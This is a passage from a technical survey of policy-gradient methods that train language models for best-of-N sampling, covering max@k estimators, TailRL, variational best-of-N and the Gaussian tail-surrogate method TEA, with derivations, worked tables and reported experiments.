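A developer who can sample large rollout groups can train on V_N directly, without assuming a shape for the reward distribution. The available methods differ mainly in how they turn a group's rewards into advantages. All of them are limited by the group size, because m rollouts contain little information about the maximum of many more than m completions.

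### The exact advantage of a completion

V_N depends on the policy through all N draws, so its gradient has one term for each of them:

∇V_N = E[ max(R_1, …, R_N) · Σ ∇log π(y_i) ],

where π(y_i) is the probability of the i-th completion. By symmetry the N terms have the same average, so we can keep one and multiply by N. Let M_k be the highest reward among k other completions. The weight on a completion with reward r is then E[max(r, M_(N−1))], the expected maximum of a set that is certain to include it. Subtracting V_N, which is the same for every completion, gives the advantage:

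A_N(r) = E[max(r, M_(N−1))] − E[M_N], with ∇V_N = N · E[A_N(R) ∇log π(y)].

At N = 1 this is r − E[R], the usual advantage for average reward.

A small increase in r raises the maximum only if the other N − 1 rewards are all lower, which has probability F(r)^(N−1). That probability is the slope of A_N, which is close to 0 for ordinary completions at large N and close to 1 for the very best.

When rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a completion's reward r is also its quantile, and N · A_N(r) = r^N − 1/(N+1).

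| Reward | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.059 | −0.015 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.059 | −0.015 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.031 | −0.015 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.126 | −0.014 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.793 | 0.510 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.941 | 0.985 |

At N = 64, a completion at the 80th percentile is worth almost the same as one at the 10th, because either would almost never be selected. Moving from the 90th percentile to the 99th raises a completion's value by 0.52, more than half the range.

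### Crediting only the winner

The simplest estimator samples m = N completions and sets each one's advantage to the amount the group's maximum reward would fall without it. Only the completion with the highest reward can have a nonzero advantage, which is its reward minus the second-highest. In the four-completion example from the first section, with rewards 1.2, −0.4, 2.7 and 0.9, the third completion gets an advantage of 2.7 − 1.2 = 1.5 and the others get zero. The estimate is unbiased because the amount subtracted from the maximum for each completion is the highest reward among the others, which doesn't depend on that completion.

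It is also wasteful, since only one completion in each group contributes to the update. With right-or-wrong rewards, that completion has a non-zero advantage only if it is the group's sole correct answer. For groups of 16 rollouts, the probability of this peaks at 38%, when the policy is right one time in 16, and is only 0.02% when the policy is right half the time.

*Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) trains a population of policies to succeed as a set. It replaces the runner-up's reward with the group mean to get a more frequent signal, so the winner in the example would receive 2.7 − 1.1 = 1.6. If several completions tie for first, the method picks one of them at random as the winner.

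Replacing the runner-up baseline with the group mean makes the estimate biased. On a prompt that the policy answers correctly 1% of the time, a correct completion in a group of 16 has an average advantage of about 0.86 with the runner-up baseline and 0.87 with the group mean. On a prompt that it answers correctly half the time, the averages are 0.00003 and 0.06. The group mean therefore keeps reinforcing correct completions on prompts that best-of-16 already solves almost every time.

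### Averaging over smaller sets

A group of m rollouts contains many sets of size k, and using all of them makes the estimate less noisy. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, worked out how to do this for any k up to m. Their target is V_k, which this literature calls max@k, or pass@k when the rewards are 0 or 1. The method credits the maximum of every k-member set to each of its members. Sorting the rewards from lowest to highest avoids listing the sets, and the credit for the i-th is

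s_i = [ C(i−1, k−1) r_(i) + Σ_(j>i) C(j−2, k−2) r_(j) ] / C(m, k).

The first coefficient is the one in the subset average from the previous section, and the others count the sets that contain completion i but have r_(j) as their maximum. (C(a, b) is zero when b exceeds a.) *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) derives the same weights differently and extends them to completions sampled from a slightly older version of the policy. The exact correction for old samples multiplies k probability ratios for every set, which is too slow, so the paper uses an approximation that holds when the ratios are close to 1.

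*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) points out that the raw credits give some incorrect completions positive weight. With 16 rollouts, one of them correct, and k = 8, each wrong answer receives 7/15 of the right answer's credit, because it appears in 7/15 of the sets that contain the right answer. On average the common part cancels, so this adds noise but not bias. In their experiments, Walder and Karkhanis credit a completion with the maximum of each set it belongs to, minus the maximum of that set's other k − 1 members. A wrong answer then gets zero, but no completion ever gets a negative advantage.

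Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, remove the remaining offset. Their advantage is the average maximum over the k-member sets that include the completion, minus the average over those that exclude it. This is the sample version of A_k, and it sums to zero within every group. For the running example it gives:

| Reward | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
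|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 2.13 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.13 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.27 | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| −0.4 | −2.00 | −0.60 | −0.50 |

In mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, centering cut estimated gradient variance by 77.4% compared with Walder and Karkhanis's version. It also improved pass@256 by 2.4% for that model and 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five benchmarks, although both runs trained for k = 2. The method requires k to be at most m − 1.

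### Why a small group cannot target a large N

In the table's last column, k is almost equal to the group size, and every advantage depends only on the gap of 1.5 between the two highest rewards, which varies a great deal from group to group. Walder and Karkhanis found that their estimator's variance rises as k approaches m, and their results suggest that this matters in practice. They trained Gemma2-9B on the MATH problems with 16 rollouts per problem. The last row below uses the runner-up baseline on the full group.

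| Training target | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 22.2% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 42.6% |
| k = 4 | 21.3% | 34.9% | 41.7% | 47.1% |
| k = 8 | 20.7% | 33.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| k = 16, runner-up baseline | 19.5% | 31.2% | 39.3% | 44.8% |

Training for the same pass@k used in evaluation works up to k = 8, but training for pass@16 gives a worse pass@16 than training for k = 8 or even k = 4. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to variance. Training for k = 8 lowers single-sample accuracy by 1.5 points, a loss they could avoid by training with k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 afterwards.

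When k exceeds m, every estimator of pass@k computed from m right-or-wrong results is biased. If a completion is correct with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, a polynomial of degree k in p. The expected value of any statistic computed from m such results is a polynomial of degree at most m, so it cannot equal pass@k for every p unless m is at least k, as Walder and Karkhanis prove. The same degree argument applies to the gradient.

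A developer with 8 rollouts per prompt can train for k = 8 and deploy at N = 64, but the two targets favor different completions. A completion at the 90th percentile has a 48% chance of beating 7 others but only a 0.1% chance of beating 63. Training for N = 64 from 8 rollouts requires an assumption about the tail, such as the Gaussian one that Li and colleagues use to extrapolate from m rollouts.

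### Weighting completions by rank

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, propose a formula that accepts any N. It multiplies each GRPO advantage by

N · (P_<)^(N−1),

where P_< is the probability that another completion scores lower, which the method estimates from the completion's rank in its rollout group. For continuous rewards this is the density of the winner's quantile from the first section, so the rule scales each completion's usual advantage by its chance of winning. It is a smoother relative of winner-only credit with the group mean, and it has a similar bias: it measures a completion against the average, whereas the exact advantage measures it against the completion it would displace. Ousherovitch and Tewari derive the rule by ignoring how a change in one completion's probability affects the others, and accept that this may understate the learning signal.

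The formula can be applied with N = 64 and a group of 8, but the estimated rank is then much too coarse. The correct multiplier is 34 for a completion at quantile 0.99 and 2.5 for one at 0.95, and 8 rollouts are too few to distinguish these quantiles. The multiplier for the top completion in the group is 0.014 if its quantile is estimated as 7/8, by including it in the comparison group, and 64 if the estimate is 7/7, by excluding it. Ousherovitch and Tewari list severe variance inflation among the method's limitations.

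The experiments used a protein-generating language model and small targets of N = 2, 4 and 8. In one task, the reward had a modest peak that was easy to find and a higher one beyond a region of heavy penalties. Standard training settled on the lower peak, with an average reward of 3.18 for single samples and 6.54 for the best of 8. Training for best-of-8 raised these to 9.82 and 12.14. In the other task, the model had to generate a protein whose hydrophobicity offset that of a given protein. Training for best-of-8 lowered the single-sample reward from 7.26 to 5.67 but raised the best-of-8 reward from 8.31 to 9.40, which is the expected trade-off between average and maximum reward. In the first task, training for best-of-8 improved even the average reward, which standard training was supposed to maximize, so the gain there came from escaping a poor solution.

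### Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning

All the methods so far need a chosen N or k. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a single objective that covers every k. Their method, TailRL, starts from the probability that a completion's reward exceeds a threshold τ:

p(τ) = P(R > τ) = 1 − F(τ).

For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward is the area under this curve, ∫₀¹ p(τ) dτ. TailRL maximizes the average of its logarithm instead:

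J = ∫₀¹ log p(τ) dτ.

Let p be the probability that a completion exceeds a given threshold. The derivative of log p is 1/p, so a small increase in p raises log p by about 2 times that increase if half of completions already exceed the threshold, and by about 1,000 times that increase if one in a thousand does.

The link to best-of-N comes from the series log(1 − F) = −(F + F²/2 + F³/3 + …). The maximum of k draws exceeds τ with probability 1 − F(τ)^k, so V_k = ∫₀¹ (1 − F(τ)^k) dτ, and the integral of F^k is 1 − V_k. Substituting this into the series gives

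J = Σ (V_k − 1)/k, and hence ∇J = Σ (1/k) ∇V_k,

with both sums running over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The weights 1/k spread the emphasis evenly on a logarithmic scale: the values of k from 100 to 200 together get about the same weight, 0.69, as those from 1,000 to 2,000. With right-or-wrong rewards, J is the log probability of a correct answer, which an earlier method called MaxRL maximizes.

A group of m rollouts gives an unbiased estimate of this sum only up to k = m. At each threshold, the estimator divides one unit of credit equally among the completions that exceed it, and each completion adds up its shares over all the thresholds below its reward. With sorted rewards, the total credit ω follows from

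ω_(i) = ω_(i−1) + (r_(i) − r_(i−1)) / (m − i + 1).

In the running example, we count credit from the lowest reward upward. Three completions split the interval from −0.4 to 0.9 and get 0.43 each. Two split the next 0.3 and get 0.15 each, and the highest-scoring completion gets the last 1.5. The totals are 0, 0.43, 0.58 and 2.08. Subtracting their mean gives advantages of −0.78, −0.34, −0.19 and 1.31. Each advantage is a quarter of the sum of its row in the table over k = 1, 2 and 3. The sum stops at m − 1 because subtracting the group's own mean removes the k = m term.

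The next table compares the value that different objectives place on making a threshold slightly easier to exceed. All finite-group figures are for 16 rollouts.

| Completions above the threshold | Average reward | max@16 | TailRL, up to k = 16 | TailRL, every k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 13.8 | 14.9 | 100 |
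| 0.1% | 1 | 15.8 | 15.9 | 1,000 |

TailRL and max@16 weight rare rewards almost identically. At thresholds that most completions exceed, max@16 gives almost no weight, while TailRL gives at least as much as ordinary training. This should help TailRL preserve the quality of single samples. With 16 rollouts, however, neither method approximates the right weights for a large N. For N = 1,000, the exact objective would put a weight of 368 on the threshold that 0.1% of completions exceed and 0.04 on the one that 1% exceed, whereas TailRL weights the two nearly equally.

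The theory assumes bounded rewards but no particular distribution. The bound matters for the full objective because log p(τ) is minus infinity at any threshold the policy can't exceed. The finite-group advantages depend only on gaps between observed rewards, so a developer could also compute them from unbounded reward-model scores. The reward scale still matters. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that weighting some thresholds more than others is equivalent to applying an increasing transformation to the rewards first.

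### What TailRL achieved in experiments

The first experiment used a task small enough to compute J exactly. A network drew a box around an object in an image, and the reward was the overlap with the correct box. As the group grew from 16 to 1,024 rollouts, the TailRL gradient approached the exact gradient. TailRL with 16 rollouts beat GRPO and RLOO with 1,024, both on average overlap and on the best overlap in 1,024 tries. (RLOO is similar to GRPO, but its baseline is the mean of the other rewards in the group.) With equal training compute, Walder and Karkhanis's max@k method matched TailRL on the best of 1,024 but did clearly worse on average overlap, as expected from the table of weights.

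In the second, a model had to find the shortest path through a text maze, with partial credit for getting close. Ramasubramanian and colleagues varied the starting model's success rate from about 1% down to 0.01% and trained with 16 rollouts. GRPO and RLOO learned well from the better starting points but failed to learn reliably from the worst ones, where TailRL still succeeded. The max@k method improved from every starting point, but its single-sample accuracy stayed below TailRL's.

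The third trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to click on the right element of a screenshot. TailRL and RLOO had similar accuracy with one attempt. With more attempts, RLOO soon levelled off, and TailRL needed only 8 attempts with the smaller model and 4 with the larger one to match RLOO's success rate with 1,024. These 128-fold and 256-fold reductions reflect RLOO's loss of variety as much as TailRL's strength. GRPO's success rate with 1,024 attempts was lower than TailRL's with one.

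The largest difference appeared in code optimization. Qwen3-1.7B had to rewrite slow C++ programs, and the reward was the speedup, or zero if the new program gave wrong output. Copying the input reliably gave a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of rewrites were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input, reaching over 98% correctness and an average reward just below 1. The model trained with TailRL kept trying riskier rewrites and reached an average reward of 2.92. On held-out programs, its best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO.

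TailRL thus beat GRPO and RLOO on average reward too, even though that is what they maximize. As in the first protein task, the gain came largely from continued exploration. This gain would help a product that returns a single completion. The screenshot and code experiments didn't include a max@k method, so we can't tell from them whether TailRL's mixture of every k is better than a single k. Walder and Karkhanis had seen a similar effect with max@k alone on a set of hard visual puzzles, where training Gemma2-9B for k = 8 raised held-out single-sample accuracy to 26.7%, compared with 2.0% for ordinary training.

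Every reward in the TailRL experiments came from a direct check, such as whether a box was correct or how a program did on its tests and how long it took to run. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about scores from a learned reward model, whose rarest high values may be errors.

### Training one completion to imitate the winner

A different line of work also trains on best-of-N but aims to do without it at deployment. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, fine-tune a model so that a single completion resembles the winner of N completions from the original model. Their objective minimizes the KL divergence of the trained policy from the best-of-N distribution. They also derive a simpler lower bound on it:

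(N − 1) · E[log F(R)] − KL,

where F is the original model's reward distribution and the KL divergence is measured from the original model. This has the same form as ordinary KL-penalized training, with (N − 1) log F(R) in place of the reward. At N = 100, a completion at the original model's median scores −68.6, one at the 90th percentile −10.4 and one at the 99th −1.0. Only the ranking of rewards matters, so rescaling them has no effect.

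Here N sets the strength of the KL penalty, and raising it requires no extra completions during training. But the method needs an estimate of F for each prompt, which Amini and colleagues computed in advance from up to a few hundred samples. Their estimates barely changed after about 200 samples, but that is too few to rank completions above roughly the 99.5th percentile, where 39% of best-of-100 winners lie. For summarization, they smoothed the estimates by fitting a curve.

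In a test on positive movie reviews, their method produced half of the points on the frontier of best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence, more than the fine-tuning methods PPO, DPO and BoNBoN (another imitation method). On summaries of Reddit posts with N = 100, it clearly beat PPO at low sampling temperatures, which make the output less random, and did about as well at high ones. Actual best-of-100 still did better than any of the trained models, but it used 100 times as much compute for sampling.

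BoNBoN learns from the best and worst of N sampled completions and also directly raises the likelihood of the best one. According to Bagirov and colleagues, BOND minimizes a divergence that combines both directions of KL. They treat imitating best-of-N as a separate problem from their own because it assumes that the model generates a single completion at deployment.

Imitation can still raise V_N, but it reduces the spread that best-of-N relies on. The maximum of 100 draws from a perfect imitator of best-of-100 has the same distribution as the maximum of 10,000 draws from the original model. For Gaussian rewards, the imitator's single completions average 2.51σ above the original mean, and best-of-100 sampling from the imitator adds only 1.34σ more.

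## Training with a Gaussian tail surrogate

A group of 16 or 64 completions rarely contains the rewards that determine a best-of-128 result, but it is large enough to estimate the mean and spread of the top quarter of rewards. In their May 2026 paper, Li and colleagues forecast V_N from these two estimates and train a policy to maximize the forecast as a surrogate for V_N.

### The objective and its coefficient

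For one prompt, let t be the threshold that a completion's reward exceeds with probability α. As before, M and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards above t, and the Gaussian tail fit gives the forecast

V_N ≈ M + κ_N s, where κ_N = (c_N − λ)/√δ.

The surrogate objective keeps the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

average over prompts of ( M + κ_N s − β · KL ).

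The difference c_N − λ is the distance from the tail's mean to the expected maximum, in units of σ. Dividing by √δ converts it to units of the tail's own standard deviation. For the top quarter (α = 0.25), the coefficient takes these values:

| N | c_N | κ_N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | −1.44 |
| 6 | 1.267 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 1.424 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.766 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 2.344 | 2.18 |
| 128 | 2.595 | 2.69 |
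| 256 | 2.827 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 4.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.852 | 5.25 |

The coefficient is negative for N up to 6, because even the best of six Gaussian draws is, on average, slightly below the mean of the top quarter. Training with a negative coefficient would reward a policy for narrowing its upper tail. The surrogate is therefore meant for large N, and Li and colleagues set N = 128 and α = 0.25 by default. At N = 128, increasing the tail's spread raises the objective 2.69 times as much as increasing the tail's mean by the same amount.

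The coefficient grows slowly at large N, roughly doubling from N = 128 to N = 10,000. A policy trained for one large N should therefore also work for other large values if the tail model is right.

### From the objective to a weight for each completion

A training step needs a weight for each completion, so we have to find how M and s change when the policy changes slightly. The threshold t complicates this because it also depends on the policy. If the policy makes high-reward completions more likely, more than a fraction α of all completions exceed the old threshold, so t has to rise.

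Write ∇log π(y) for the direction that makes completion y more likely, and p(t) for the density of rewards at the threshold. Since P(R ≥ t) always equals α, its gradient is zero, which gives

p(t) ∇t = E[ 1{R ≥ t} ∇log π(y) ].

Here 1{R ≥ t} is 1 for completions in the tail and 0 for the rest. Now take any fixed function f of the reward. Changing the policy affects the tail average of f by reweighting the completions in the tail and by moving the threshold, which drops completions whose value is f(t). Combining the two effects gives

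∇E[ 1{R ≥ t} f(R) ] = E[ 1{R ≥ t} (f(R) − f(t)) ∇log π(y) ].

The derivation then takes three steps.

1. Setting f(R) = R and dividing by α gives the gradient of the tail mean. Each completion in the tail has weight (R − t)/α.
2. Setting f(R) = (R − M)² gives the gradient of the tail variance, with weight ((R − M)² − (t − M)²)/α. M also changes with the policy, but this has no first-order effect on the variance because deviations from M average zero within the tail.
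3. The gradient of s is the gradient of s² divided by 2s. Multiplying it by κ_N and adding the result of step 1 gives the gradient of M + κ_N s.

Each completion in the tail therefore has weight w(R)/α, where

w(R) = (R − t) + (κ_N/(2s)) · ((R − M)² − (t − M)²),

and every completion below the threshold has weight zero. Li and colleagues call w the tail-shaped reward. Its linear term raises the tail's mean and its quadratic term widens the tail.

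The linear term is older. In finance, the mean of a tail is called the conditional value at risk, and *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) derives its gradient for systems that must avoid rare but very large losses. *Deep symbolic regression* (2019) instead uses the upper tail of the rewards to search for formulas that fit a dataset. It trains only on the best few candidates in each batch and subtracts the threshold from their rewards.

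In ordinary policy-gradient training, any constant baseline leaves the average update unchanged because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over all completions. This average is generally not zero over the tail alone, so, as *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) points out, the threshold is the only baseline that gives an unbiased gradient of a tail mean.

### Why some good completions get negative weight

Factoring the formula makes its behaviour easier to see:

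w(R) = (R − t) · ( 1 + κ_N (R + t − 2M)/(2s) ).

The weight is zero at the threshold and at R = 2M − t − 2s/κ_N, and negative between them. For Gaussian rewards with α = 0.25 and N = 128, these zeros are 0.67σ and 1.50σ above the mean. Only 6.7% of completions exceed the second zero, so almost three quarters of the top 25% have negative weight.

These completions are better than most, but making them more likely brings the tail's rewards closer together and reduces s. At N = 128, the loss from a smaller s outweighs any gain from a higher M. For N from 7 to 13, the coefficient is small enough that every completion in a Gaussian tail has positive weight. For N up to 6, the coefficient is negative, so training penalizes the best completions instead. At N = 2, any reward more than 2.55σ above the mean would have negative weight.

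### Tail-Extrapolated Advantage

Tail-Extrapolated Advantage (TEA) estimates these weights from a rollout group and then modifies them. For m completions to one prompt:

1. Score the completions and select the αm highest rewards, rounding up. The lowest of these is the estimated threshold t.
2. Compute the mean M and standard deviation s of the selected rewards. A small minimum value for s prevents division by zero.
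3. Give each selected completion the raw weight w(R)/α, and give the others zero.
4. Replace every negative weight with zero.
5. Subtract the average weight of the whole group from each completion's weight. The result is the advantage.

Training then proceeds as in GRPO, with these advantages in place of the usual ones.

Suppose m = 16 and the four highest rewards are 10, 8, 7 and 6. With α = 0.25, these four form the tail, so t = 6, M = 7.75 and s = 1.479. At N = 128, κ_N/(2s) is 0.910.

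| Reward | Linear term | Quadratic term | w(R) | After dividing by α and clipping | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 23.3 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 2 | −2.73 | −0.73 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 7 | 1 | −2.28 | −1.28 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Other twelve | – | – | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

Without the clipping in step 4, the update would lower the probability of the completions that scored 8 and 7 while giving zero weight to the twelve that scored below 6. Clipping leaves credit only for the best completion. TEA's update for this group then has the same direction as winner-only credit after centering, and the two methods differ only in how much weight they give this group relative to other groups.

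The runner-up baseline and TEA differ more when two completions are nearly tied for first. If the second-highest reward were 9.9 instead of 8, the runner-up baseline would give the winner a credit of 0.1 and everything else zero. TEA would give the top two completions w(R) values of 2.6 and 2.3, so both would become more likely. TEA also spreads credit over more completions in larger groups. With exact Gaussian tail statistics, about four completions in a group of 64 have rewards above the second zero of w(R), compared with about one in a group of 16.

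With pass/fail rewards (1 or 0), the tail is far from Gaussian. In a group of 16 completions, each correct answer has a w(R) of 2.6 if it is the only one and 1.0 if there are two. With three correct answers, w(R) is −0.6, which TEA clips to zero. With four or more, every reward in the tail equals the threshold, so all weights are zero. TEA therefore learns only from prompts with one or two correct answers in the group. This isn't unreasonable for N = 128, since best-of-128 almost never fails on a prompt that the policy answers correctly three times in 16, but the specific weights have no justification for pass/fail rewards. Li and colleagues leave such rewards to future work.

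### Comparison with the exact advantage

The exact advantage from the previous section never decreases as the reward rises, because a higher reward can't lower the expected maximum. The raw surrogate weight, however, decreases as the reward rises from the threshold to the middle of the tail. The next table compares the two for standard Gaussian rewards at N = 128, assuming a group so large that t, M and s are exact. The exact column includes the factor N from the gradient formula, and each column averages zero over all completions.

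| Reward, in σ above the mean | Exact | Raw surrogate | Clipped surrogate (TEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.35 | −0.28 | −0.51 |
| 1 | −0.35 | −2.08 | −0.51 |
| 1.5 | −0.35 | −0.31 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 2.5 | 14.8 | 19.7 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 37.9 | 37.6 |

The exact and raw weights differ even though the rewards here are perfectly Gaussian. The surrogate equals V_N, up to a tiny error, for a policy with Gaussian tails. Its gradient also depends on how M and s change with the policy, and it matches the gradient of V_N only if the tails stay Gaussian during that change. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that their tail condition holds for every prompt and every setting of the policy's parameters.

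If the policy can only shift or stretch a Gaussian reward distribution, both sets of weights give the same gradient, with V_128 rising by 1 per unit of μ and by 2.59 per unit of σ. But a language model can change in other ways. For example, it could make completions 1σ above the mean more likely and completions at the mean less likely, without changing the rest. V_128 would barely change, because neither kind is likely to be the best of 128. The surrogate would fall, though, because the top quarter would contain more of the mediocre completions at 1σ.

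Clipping removes this error because, for any positive κ_N, the clipped weight never falls as the reward rises, so it ranks completions in the same order as the exact advantage. But clipping also changes the gradient when the reward distribution shifts or stretches. In the Gaussian case above, the clipped weights give a slope of 1.24 per unit of μ instead of 1, and 2.63 per unit of σ instead of 2.59. The clipped objective therefore puts modestly more relative weight on the mean.

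Neither version matches the exact weights at the top. A completion at 2σ gets about 15 times its exact weight, and one at 3σ gets about two thirds of its exact weight. The exact weight rises steeply around the typical maximum reward, but the surrogate is limited to a quadratic curve across the whole top quarter.

### How accurate the gradient estimate is

Li and colleagues prove error bounds for the unclipped estimator, which corresponds to steps 1 to 3 of the algorithm. They measure its error against the gradient of the surrogate, not the gradient of V_N. For sufficiently large m,

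bias ≤ C √(log N)/m,
variance ≤ C log N/m.

Bias is the distance between the average estimate and the surrogate's gradient. The theorem also requires ∇log π(y) to be bounded and the spread of the tails to have a lower bound. The constant C depends on these bounds and on α.

The bias has two sources. First, t, M and s are estimates that enter the formula nonlinearly, so their errors don't average out completely. Second, each completion helps determine the statistics that set its own weight. An exceptional reward raises both M and s, which makes it look less exceptional. In a tail of four with three equal rewards, the top completion's w(R) is about 2.6 times its lead over the others, however large the lead. If M and s were fixed, the weight would grow with the square of the lead. The proof handles this dependence by recomputing the statistics with one completion left out, which changes them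 by an amount of order 1/m on average.

N affects both bounds only through its logarithm. Going from N = 100 to N = 10,000 doubles the variance bound and raises the bias bound by 41%. Doubling m exactly offsets the increase in the variance bound and more than offsets the increase in the bias bound. For right-or-wrong rewards, no unbiased estimator of pass@N exists when m is below N. Here, the Gaussian assumption makes it possible to extrapolate from m rewards to a much larger N. The bounds give little information about very small groups because they don't specify how large m must be. With m = 16, all three tail statistics come from four rewards.

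For a single prompt, the typical size of the noise is the square root of the variance, which shrinks like 1/√m and soon exceeds the bias. Averaging over the P prompts in a training batch divides the variance by P but leaves the bias unchanged. The paper's result for a whole training run has the same structure. Over T steps with learning rate γ, the average squared length of the surrogate's gradient is at most a constant times

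(initial shortfall)/(γT) + log N/m² + γ(log N + β²)/P,

where the initial shortfall is the gap between the objective's highest possible value and its value at the start. A small gradient means that training has nearly reached a point where no small change to the policy improves the surrogate. More steps reduce the first term, and larger batches or a lower learning rate reduce the last. The middle term comes from the bias and remains however long training runs, unless m increases.

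### Prefix-TEA

Prefix-TEA reduces the bias by combining estimates from groups of different sizes. Suppose the estimate from n completions has an average error of b/n plus smaller terms of order 1/n². Doubling the estimate from 64 completions and subtracting the estimate from 32 cancels the b/n terms, because 2b/64 − b/32 = 0, and leaves only the smaller terms. Statisticians call this a generalized jackknife. The weights must add up to 1, and the weights divided by their group sizes must add up to 0.

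Prefix-TEA avoids sampling extra completions by using the first 40, 48, 56 and 64 members of one group of 64. It computes separate tail statistics and clipped weights for each prefix.

| Prefix size | Combination weight | Weight divided by size |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −1.829 | −0.0457 |
| 48 | −0.154 | −0.0032 |
| 56 | 1.043 | 0.0186 |
| 64 | 1.941 | 0.0303 |

Of the many combinations that satisfy the two conditions, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights, which helps limit the variance. With enough prefixes, the same construction can cancel more terms, so that the bias falls like √(log N)/m^k for any chosen whole number k while the variance stays of order log N/m. The main version uses k = 2.

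The drawback is a much noisier estimate. Suppose a completion would have the same clipped weight A in every prefix that contains it. If it was among the first 40 sampled, it appears in all four prefixes, its contributions cancel, and it gets zero credit. Its credit is 2.9A if it was sampled 41st to 48th, 3.1A if 49th to 56th, and 1.9A if 57th to 64th. The average over all 64 positions is A, as it should be, but the credit in any one group depends heavily on the order in which the policy happened to generate its completions. In practice the tail statistics differ somewhat between prefixes, so the cancellation is only approximate.

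The theorem for Prefix-TEA covers a different version from the one Li and colleagues use to train language models. The theoretical version splits the rollouts in half, estimates the tail statistics from one half and applies the weights to the other, which removes the second source of bias described above. The practical version uses the same rollouts for both steps and clips negative weights, so the bound of order 1/m² doesn't apply to it.

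### A simulation with a known gradient

Li and colleagues test the bias and variance predictions on an artificial problem with one prompt and standard Gaussian rewards. The policy has two parameters. Raising the first makes rewards above 1.0 more likely, and raising the second does the same for rewards above 1.5. With α = 0.25 and N = 128, they calculate the surrogate's gradient exactly and compare the estimates with it.

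| m | TEA bias | TEA variance | Prefix-TEA bias | Prefix-TEA variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 1.144 |
| 1,024 | 0.0048 | 0.0061 | 0.00089 | 0.199 |
| 4,096 | 0.0013 | 0.0015 | 0.000059 | 0.047 |

The results agree with the theory. When m rises 16-fold, TEA's bias falls by a factor of about 16 and Prefix-TEA's by a factor of about 250. But Prefix-TEA's variance is 30 to 48 times TEA's. Using eight prefixes instead of four lowers Prefix-TEA's variance by 17% to 27%, which doesn't change the comparison much.

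For a batch of P prompts, the mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance divided by P. At every group size in the table, TEA has the lower error when P = 2,048, and Prefix-TEA has the lower error when P = 65,536. Based on the table, the two methods' errors are equal at about 5,500 prompts for m = 256 and about 28,000 for m = 4,096. Li and colleagues conclude that Prefix-TEA suits large groups and large batches, but a large group alone doesn't help it. TEA's squared bias falls faster than the variance as m grows, so larger groups need more prompts before correcting the bias is worthwhile.

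The simulation doesn't test whether the surrogate itself is a good guide to V_128. Making all rewards above 1.0 or 1.5 more likely creates a jump in the density at that threshold, so the tail doesn't stay Gaussian. The surrogate's gradient in the two parameters is about (0.33, 0.49), whereas the gradient of V_128 is about (0.29, 0.33). The two differ by a vector of length 0.17, which is eight times TEA's bias at m = 256, and increasing m would not reduce this difference.

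Much of that gap affects only the length of the update, since the two gradients point in nearly the same direction (their cosine similarity is 0.99). With clipping and unlimited completions, the gradient would be about (0.43, 0.48), which is parallel to the gradient of V_128 but 47% longer. The clipped estimator would therefore give a better direction for improving best-of-128, but it would fail the simulation's test because its bias of about 0.10 would not shrink with more completions.

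## What the experiments with the tail surrogate found

In their May 2026 paper, Li and colleagues trained language models with TEA and measured best-of-N rewards on prompts not used in training. TEA scored higher than GRPO and every other method in the main comparison. However, a version of GRPO that only rescales the advantages, with no tail model, achieved about 60% of TEA's gain.

### The main experiment

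The policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. Each method trained for up to 450 steps with 64 completions per prompt and the same learning rate and KL coefficient (β = 0.1). The methods differed only in how they turned a group's rewards into advantages. TEA used the top quarter of each group and a target of N = 128.

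To choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model), Li and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 128 validation prompts every 25 steps. They kept the checkpoint whose top ten completions per prompt had the highest average reward. For Gaussian rewards, this average is close to the expected maximum of only five draws. They then sampled 256 completions for each of 250 held-out prompts, split them into groups of N and averaged the highest reward from each group.

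The comparison included GRPO and GRPO-Z, which also divides by the group's standard deviation. GRPO-Z is closer to common practice. For example, the TRL training library, which *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) uses for mathematics and code, also includes this division.

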